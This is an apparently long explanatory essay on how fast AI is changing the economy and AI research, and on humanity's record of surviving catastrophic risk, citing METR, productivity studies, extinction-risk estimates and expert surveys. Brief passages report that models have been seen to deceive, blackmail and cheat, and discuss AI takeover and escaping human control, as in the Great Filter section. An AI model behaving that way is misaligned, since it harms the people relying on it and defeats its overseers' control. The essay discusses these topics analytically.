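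The later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that "normal" does not mean predictable. Chatbots that people treat as companions, and delusions encouraged by flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which the guide counts among the predicted risks that have not materialised. Social effects come from how people and a technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. On this view, some effects could still arrive early, because a lonely teenager can start using a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to approve it.

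In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts much of the case for slow diffusion but argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. This is correct, since farming spread slowly and was still a break with the past. But neither this objection nor Manheim's reply, that people suffered badly from technologies as normal as steam, is evidence against the forecast of slow change.

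Two other objections concern the mechanism itself. The first is that AI might do much of the work of reorganizing a firm around it, by rewriting old software, drafting procedures and training staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Regulators would still have to permit these changes and managers would have to trust the AI, so this objection is much stronger for a software company than for a hospital. The second is that AI developers don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their inventions. They can use a model to help build the next one as soon as they finish training it, and most of the obstacles to diffusion are outside their companies.

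### How fast capabilities are improving

Most of the evidence on that last point comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

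Their main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This would mean Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. The index measures capability on tasks with checkable answers, and METR is unsure how well it reflects broader ability.

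With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The data also depend on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no change in the underlying pace.

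Faster progress in AI does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a similar index for the whole industry and finds that progress became about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, before AI systems could do much research. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI doing research therefore had little to do with that speedup, and a new training method could produce another.

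METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. AI systems had not yet made major contributions to model training without human help. METR adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the 80 per cent estimate on trust, and it is less well supported than the 1.9-fold acceleration itself.

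If the explanation is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add:

capability growth = compute growth + algorithm growth

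Suppose compute and algorithms had each been growing by one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still grows by one, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

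A tenfold speed-up is close to the 12-fold one that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, although METR gave those answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them. A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would, hypothetically, give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If the remaining 60 per cent, working with agents, would do as much as the full team without them, agents raise each person's output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Hypothetical trades are poor evidence, and the two figures come from different companies, but the gap between 1.7 and 10 is too large to treat the speed-up of researchers as a measured quantity.

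OpenAI's task results are a more direct measure of capability. Its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. However, staff choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the period, so part of the rise may reflect better choices. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent system, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

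### How fast people are taking it up

Adoption inside these companies has been very quick. According to The Rundown AI, the average OpenAI researcher uses agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, an elevenfold increase. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. These figures measure activity rather than results, so an agent's eight hours on a useless experiment count as much as eight hours on a good one.

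Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. By its index, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, which is a reason for caution about the exact level but seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

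Outside the AI companies, many people tried AI very early, but most of them used it lightly. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that about 39 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent adoption three years after the first mass-market model. This comparison makes AI's spread look more impressive than it was, because a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot could be free. Bick and colleagues estimated that people used AI for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

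Agents have since spread well beyond programmers. OpenAI, which sells Codex, reports in *How enterprises put AI to work* that between February 2026 and the time of writing, the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. Lawyers started from a much smaller base, so the larger multiple does not mean that more lawyers than engineers use it. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes a widening gap between firms that have the same models. The leading firms hand whole tasks to agents and give them the tools and background information they need, while others use AI mainly for assistance. This looks much like the difference between factory owners who gave each machine its own motor and those who connected one large motor to the old shafts.

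Revenue is probably a better sign of serious use than the number of users, because customers have to pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Growth in early 2026 was equivalent to 8-fold over a full year, although a rate measured over part of a year often doesn't last. Todd attributes the acceleration largely to Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and made up a growing share of the total. No comparable figure for steam or electricity is nearly as high. But revenue measures what firms pay for AI, and they may pay for years before they learn to profit from it, as many did with computers.

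### What the extra work produces

Software is the best place to look for results, since programmers adopted AI first and leave public records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with data on which AI tools they used. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't, before and after the change. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

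Most of the increase in developers' output did not reach users. Developers who nearly tripled their commits started 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps and no increase in total app use.

This design cannot fully separate the effect of a tool from the enthusiasm of the people who choose it, as randomised experiments can. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three such experiments, in which companies gave an early coding assistant to a random selection of their developers, 4,867 people in all. Those who used it completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. The assistant only suggested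 completions, and the result is broadly similar to the 40 per cent that Demirer and colleagues found for tools of that kind, though the two studies counted different things. Nobody has run an experiment of that size on the agents of 2026.

Demirer and colleagues blame weak links, the steps in software development that AI has not made much faster. People still decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. The paper estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At 0, a firm cannot make up for scarce human effort by using more AI, while at 1 it can, but with diminishing returns.

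An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a ρ of −3 in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for weak links, since ρ = 1 − 1/0.25. That is far below the range they use for the whole economy, so software development appears to be a much tighter bottleneck. With a ρ of −3, making half of all tasks practically free raises output about 2.5-fold, and doing the same for nine-tenths raises it about 22-fold.

An elasticity that low would also be a problem for Cotra's calculation, because her square root implies an elasticity of 1 between researchers' labour and experiments. If it were 0.25, with both inputs equally important at the start, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up the discovery of algorithms by only about 26 per cent. Faster labour alone could not then explain a doubling of overall progress. Three explanations are possible, and the figures published so far cannot settle which is right: labour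 and compute replace each other more easily in AI research than AI and people do in software, AI is also helping researchers to get more from each experiment, or the benchmarks overstate the acceleration.

### Fast in the laboratory, slow outside it

So far, AI has departed from the gradual pattern in one industry and mostly followed it elsewhere. At the leading AI companies, capability and adoption have both increased within months. Other firms have also adopted AI quickly by historical standards, but its effects shrink at every step between the programmer and the user, much as David would have expected. Total app usage, the closest of these measures to an effect on society, has not changed.

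Earlier technologies also spread quickly in a few places first. New industries took up electric motors well before old ones did. AI companies are an especially favourable setting for AI because their staff understand the tools, a computer can check much of the work, and no regulator has to approve an experiment. Unlike the earlier technologies, AI might also help design better versions of itself. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper for other engines but did not improve the engines' design. The growth models in which AI restores the old feedback between output and ideas depend on AI improving AI research. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms is therefore weak evidence about how capable the systems will be in a few years.

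The 30 per cent rise in releases is better evidence about wages and output than the 180 per cent rise in commits, at least until AI can do the remaining human steps. AI has plainly not met Garfinkel's condition for a change on the scale of farming or industry, which is that it replaces people in most domains. If the agents learn to review code and judge what is worth building, the gap between commits and releases should narrow, and the change would appear first in software.

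Slow diffusion is only partly reassuring, because safeguards spread slowly too. Courts, regulators and safety inspectors are among the slowest to adopt new technology. A criminal can use a capable model without getting institutional approval, and a company that uses its current model to help train the next can finish before outside inspectors have learned to test the current one.

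## The record of survival: has humanity passed through bottlenecks before?

If safeguards may arrive late, humanity's record of surviving danger matters. Humanity has survived every disaster so far, and some take this as a sign that it will survive advanced AI too. Others call AI a bottleneck that humanity might not get through.

### A population of 1,280

Hu and colleagues (2023) make the most dramatic claim about a past bottleneck in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. From the DNA of 3,154 living people, they inferred that our ancestors shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed at that level for some 117,000 years. Science News' *Extreme cold may have nearly wiped out human ancestors 900,000 years ago* gives the team's pre-crash estimate as 58,600 to 135,000. The whole population would have been larger than 1,280, since that figure counts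 only those who bred, but a fall of nearly 99 per cent would still have brought it close to extinction.

DNA can hold traces of ancient population sizes. The ancestral lines of any two copies of the same stretch of DNA eventually meet in a common ancestor as they are traced back, and they usually meet sooner in a small population. N breeding individuals have 2N copies, so two lines have a 1 in 2N chance of meeting in any one generation. With 1,280 breeders and generations of 24 years, about 85 per cent of the pairs of lines that were still separate when they reached the bottleneck would have met during it, compared with about 4 per cent with 58,600 breeders.

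Nobody can observe these meetings directly, so Hu and colleagues counted how many copies of each genetic variant appear in the sample, then tallied how many variants are rare, how many are fairly common, and so on. Their program, FitCoal, calculates the tally that a given history of population sizes should produce and searches for the history whose tally best matches the observed one.

However, very different population histories can produce almost the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history with a mild decline and no crash that would produce nearly the same tally as the bottleneck. They gave FitCoal the exact tally for this history, without random noise, and its estimate still showed a severe crash. Two other programs, given DNA simulated under the same history, roughly recovered the mild decline.

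Another problem is that Hu's team detected the crash directly only in African populations. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should have left traces in everyone's genome. A later bottleneck, when a small group left Africa, may have obscured the older one in non-Africans. An early version of the study, *Genomic inference of a human super bottleneck in the Early Stone Age* (Hu, Hao and colleagues, 2021), reported that further analysis confirmed the crash in all 40 non-African populations. Critics remain unconvinced, and *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than one without it.

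Members of the original team have defended their result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They checked both FitCoal and mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their alternative history, against ten billion simulations. FitCoal calculated the expected tallies more accurately and found a simulated bottleneck that mushi missed. This supports FitCoal, but Deng and colleagues had objected that it reports crashes that never happened, and detecting a crash that did happen doesn't rule that out.

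The defenders also think the fossils fit their account. Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum, who reviewed the 2023 paper, is less sure. He told Ashworth in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that people were living at several sites during the supposed crash, so either it didn't happen or it affected only some people.

Hu's model also treats our ancestors as a single population that mated at random, which may be wrong. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, fit modern genomes much better with two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. Their model also has a severe bottleneck, but it comes soon after the split and affects only the population that supplied about 80 per cent of today's ancestry. Scally told Taub (2024),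 in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*, that present-day genetic differences reveal very little about anything earlier than about 200,000 years ago, a limitation that applies to his own model as well.

A population crash among our ancestors 900,000 years ago now looks unlikely, though nobody has disproved it. If it happened, it would show that a small population can last a very long time. It would not show that people can control a danger they have created, because the suspected cause is a colder and drier climate.

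The eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago is another popular candidate for a near-extinction. It was the most severe eruption of the past two million years, and some researchers proposed that the resulting cold killed most humans. Most specialists now doubt this. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports that some climate records from Africa contain no sign of a severe volcanic winter, that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes had no bottleneck at the time. These records could miss a brief disaster followed by a quick recovery.

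### What survival proves

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found a way to estimate natural risk without listing every possible disaster. If the chance of extinction each year is a small constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

P = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be only about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A weaker test excludes any risk that would have given humanity less than a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long. The table shows the results of both tests for this record, for longer ones, and for the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons.

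| Record of survival | Highest yearly risk at the 10 per cent threshold | Highest yearly risk at the one-in-a-million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Since 1945, 81 years | 2.8 per cent | 16 per cent |

The chance that the risk is below the limit also depends on how likely a high risk seemed before anyone looked at the record, so the 10 per cent threshold doesn't mean that chance is 90 per cent.

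The upper limits on natural extinction risk are reassuring, and they cover unknown dangers as well as asteroids and volcanoes. But they apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, and the risk from new natural diseases may have risen because air travel could spread them much further. Even so, anyone who estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that such a disease will end humanity has to explain how modern life made these diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be.

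Humanity's survival since 1945 rules out only very high levels of risk. Even a yearly risk of 2.8 per cent, which would give humanity only about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a century, is just compatible with the past 81 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving those years would have been 44 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the paper's three authors, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk had been one in six per century since 1945, humanity would still have had an 86 per cent chance of reaching 2026, so survival so far can't distinguish his figure from a risk close to zero. The record for highly capable AI covers only a few years.

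### Nobody observes their own extinction

Past survival is also questionable evidence of low risk, because anyone who studies the past belongs to a species that has survived, however great the danger was. If a species always needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of survival, even if the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 and the odds against lasting that long were hundreds of millions to one. Scientists could therefore infer nothing about the risk from that long record.

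Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that the time a species needs to develop science is unlikely to be fixed. If chance plays a part, a few lucky species will develop it early. In one of their examples, species survive for an average of about 1,000 years, while science takes an average of a million years to appear. Nearly all of these species die out before developing science, and the few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years, so they have a short history. Humans have a long history, which is evidence that the risk was low. In this version of the model, allowing for the fact that only surviving species can study their past less than doubles the upper limits on natural extinction risk.

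Their answer fails if early science was practically impossible, so they looked for evidence that its timing could vary. People in parts of Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but these became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years suggests that the timing was not fixed. The fossils of other species provide a separate check, because human scientists could exist whether or not those species survived. Typical extinction rates for mammals are well below the limit for humans, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

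The problem is harder to avoid for the nuclear age, because if humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would be alive in 2026 to know it. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence, but if it does, the 81-year record rules out even less than the table suggests.

### Nuclear near-misses

Near-misses provide information that a count of safe years leaves out. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, objected. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

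John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine his guess with an assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone by blocking out sunlight. Neither figure was measured, but together they imply a risk of extinction that year of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

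Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors to notice them, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence about the risk of war than humanity's survival is about the risk of extinction. If there had been five crises, each with a one in three chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only 13 per cent. Either few crises were as dangerous as Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis was, or humanity was lucky.

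Historians can read the near-misses as evidence of either luck or resilience, since something stopped the escalation each time. In Petrov's case, it was his doubt about a machine's report. Such doubt is hard to count on, and it would be easy to lose if governments let automated systems decide when to fire.

### Power without wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the bottleneck idea its best-known form. He imagined that many planets go through the same sequence, in which life evolves, becomes intelligent and invents technology that can destroy it. Some civilisations limit how that technology may be used and survive what he called the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan thought the root of the danger was that people had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord accepts this diagnosis and regards AI as one of the greatest dangers.

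Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies the same idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei describes AI as a rite of passage and doubts that humanity's institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the 38-page essay the day it came out, 26 January 2026.

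Amodei describes the danger by imagining that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027 and can take ten actions for every one a human takes. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most people out of work or destabilize the world by changing it too fast.

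Amodei thinks humanity cannot avoid this passage but can survive it. He rejects the argument that training must produce power-seeking AI systems, because real models have turned out much stranger and less single-minded than that theory predicts. He makes the more modest argument that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, that some such behaviour may prove both persistent and destructive, and that its consequences will grow as models become more capable. He says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

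The word *adolescence* makes those odds sound better than the evidence supports. Nearly every teenager becomes an adult, because growing up is a biological process and people who have already been through it are there to help. Neither is true of a civilisation, and nobody has seen one grow up. The metaphor assumes a comforting ending, and it is the kind of parallel Tooze objects to. Amodei's evidence from real models doesn't depend on it, although he has a commercial interest in people believing that companies like his can build such systems safely.

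### Is AI the Great Filter?

The galaxy is old and may have billions of habitable planets, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. One explanation is a *Great Filter*, an obstacle that stops almost all life from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. The term comes from Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the growth modes. In The Conversation, the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that the filter is superintelligent AI, which could arrive before a civilisation has settled other planets.

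Garrett estimates that technological civilisations may typically last less than 100 years. If a civilisation able to send radio signals arose somewhere in the galaxy every 20 years and each lasted 100 years, about five would exist at any one time. If each lasted a million years, there would be 50,000, and astronomers would have a much better chance of finding one. His own calculation, based on optimistic assumptions about how often civilisations arise, gives only a handful at a time.

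The 100 years rests on assumptions, however. Garrett measures from about 1960, when humans became able to send and receive signals between the stars, to about 2040, when he expects superintelligent AI, and assumes that AI then ends the civilisation. The calculation shows that few civilisations will be around to detect if AI destroys them this quickly, but it gives no reason to think that AI does so.

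Other explanations fit the silence just as well. The filter may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life or of the complex cell, although biologists disagree about how unlikely those steps were. Astronomers have also searched only a small part of the galaxy. A filter as late as AI would have to stop almost every civilisation that reached it. If 1,000 civilisations had reached this stage before us and 99 per cent of them failed, about ten would still have been free to spread.

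A more specific objection is that AI systems might survive their makers. A machine that took over a planet could gather energy and materials from others, and might be easier to detect than the civilisation it replaced. AI takeovers would then not explain why we have found no signs of other civilisations. Garrett's scenario accounts for this, because he imagines rival states handing military power to AI systems that fight each other until they destroy everything, including themselves. But the filter is then a war from which neither people nor machines recover, and it has to happen in almost every civilisation. AI systems might also survive without spreading or becoming detectable, but that would explain the lack of signs only if nearly all of them did so.

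Garrett may be right to worry about giving AI control of weapons, since that would remove people like Petrov from the decision. The support for that worry comes from how armies behave on Earth, and the lack of detected signals from other civilizations adds very little to it.

### How much is one safe century worth?

It seems obvious that the greater the danger, the more valuable it is to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

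v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century and each century survived is worth v, the expected value of the future is 0.8v ÷ 0.2, or 4v. If people could remove all the risk this century but none of the risk in later ones, they would be certain to survive this century, which is worth v, and the centuries after it would be worth another 4v. The total would be 5v, only v more than before.

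If every later century is as dangerous as this one, people who escape today's catastrophe will probably not escape for long. Making this century safe therefore adds only v, the value of one century, whatever the risk is. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, for example, the future is worth 999v, but the gain is still v.

Removing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, the century is worth v and the expected future after it is worth 999v, or 1,000v in total. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the expected value is 800v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v instead of v.

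The next table gives the gain from removing this century's 20 per cent risk when the dangerous period lasts longer, or when the risk afterwards is higher or lower.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 per cent per century | Later risk 0.1 per cent | Later risk 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 centuries | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 5 centuries | 9v | 83v | 820v |
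| 10 centuries | 4v | 28v | 269v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1v |

Almost the whole 200v therefore comes from the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The period must also be short. Thorstad argues that someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do almost anything to survive, but someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

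Pessimism about risk greatly reduces the value of preventing it, even if later centuries are worth more than this one because more people live longer and better lives. Suppose the value of each century grows in proportion to how far ahead it is. Removing this century's risk then gains v/r, where v is the value of this century and r is the constant risk per century. This is 5v at a risk of 20 per cent and 500v at 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the distance ahead, the gains are 45v and about 500,000v respectively.

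A better reply is that nobody needs to be sure of the time of perils hypothesis. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is true in the one-century form, and the risk otherwise stays at 20 per cent, the expected gain is about 21v. Most of that gain comes from the unlikely case in which the hypothesis is true. Some people think this is a poor basis for decisions, while others accept it, as they do when they buy insurance against an unlikely loss.

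The quantity v is large, since it is the value of a whole century of human life. Avoiding a one in five chance of extinction would be among the best things anyone had ever done, even if no later generation benefited. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes the claim that it is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty. That claim helps to motivate Bostrom's rule Maxipok, that people should above all maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

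### Will the danger fall?

A later risk of 0.1 per cent per century is about 1 in 100,000 a year, slightly below the 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give as the limit on natural risk at the 10 per cent threshold. So for the gain to reach 200v, a civilisation with far more powerful technology than today's would have to be about as safe as the record shows Stone Age people were from nature. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful.

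Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who may yet acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. People have already reduced some of the dangers they created. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, though that is still enough for a catastrophe. Thorstad replies that familiar improvements are too small. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has a stake in its own people's survival, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Governments could give future generations more of a voice, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

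Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. A rich society should therefore move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, so it can climb for centuries and then drop towards zero. Some countries have reduced pollution in this way after becoming rich.

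Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts that it applies to the largest risks. Engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI come from new technology, not from consumption, and work on safety can create its own dangers. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay for safety, and future generations can't pay for it.

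Garrett, like Sagan before him, recommends settling other planets. This would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. A superintelligent AI that had taken control of Earth could easily reach a colony on Mars, and an engineered disease could travel there with people. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, because even light takes years to travel between them, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

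Thorstad leaves aside the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. A single power using AI might detect every engineered virus and prevent every war, much like the farsighted steering that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe. If such a power could arise within decades, the dangerous period might be short enough for the largest gains in the table. But people would first have to keep control of the AI or build one that was safe without human control. They would also have to prevent whoever held that power from abusing it, since a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too.

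## What experts say when asked to place AI on a historical scale

The record of past dangers doesn't settle how large or risky the change from AI will be, so people often ask experts for their judgement. Some experts have responded by signing a joint statement, and others by giving probabilities.

### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement about AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories said AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They said the results could include mass job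 losses and major gains in living standards, and called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start preparing now. Nearly 1,800 people had endorsed the statement by the time Forbes (2026) covered it.

People with very different forecasts can sign a statement worded with "may" and "could". A signatory who sees a 50 per cent chance that AI becomes radically more powerful within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then transform the economy on this scale, puts the whole scenario at 10 per cent. That person can sign honestly, and so can someone who puts it at 90 per cent. The signatures show that many experts take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

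The most surprising signatory was Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, calls him the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. Acemoglu had called much of that discussion "brainless", but he now says recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. When he signed, he spoke of redirecting AI to work for workers and society, but did not forecast how much change it would bring.

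The statement drew little direct criticism. In the Gizmodo article *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, Wright (2026) calls the comparison a Silicon Valley "trope", but mainly criticises enthusiasts who mention the wealth that industry created and leave out the inequality, mechanised warfare and carbon emissions. The statement at least warns of risks. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, did not sign. A week earlier he had pointed out that five common measures of which jobs are "exposed" to AI differ most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. If economists can't agree on which jobs are at risk, they have little basis for predicting how many will disappear.

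Other economists expected less upheaval. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), quoting the newsletter Platformer, reports that the Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. No net change is compatible with a very large transformation, because industrialization destroyed many occupations and created others.

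### AI on a technological Richter scale

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks for probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 1,400 members of the American public. The organisers listed 4,013 experts, of whom 280 (about 7 per cent) took part. Participants could also recommend colleagues.

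One question used a "technological Richter scale" devised by the writer Nate Silver. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. The panel asked how likely AI was to reach each level of "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. In mid-2025 the experts, on average, gave AI a 63 per cent chance of being at least a technology of the century, like electricity, and a 32 per cent chance of being at least a technology of the millennium, like farming. The public gave 43 and 22 per cent.

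The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

| Level of impact by 2040 | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, millennium | Farming, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8, century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
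| 7 or below | Credit cards, the video recorder | 30% | 34.5% |

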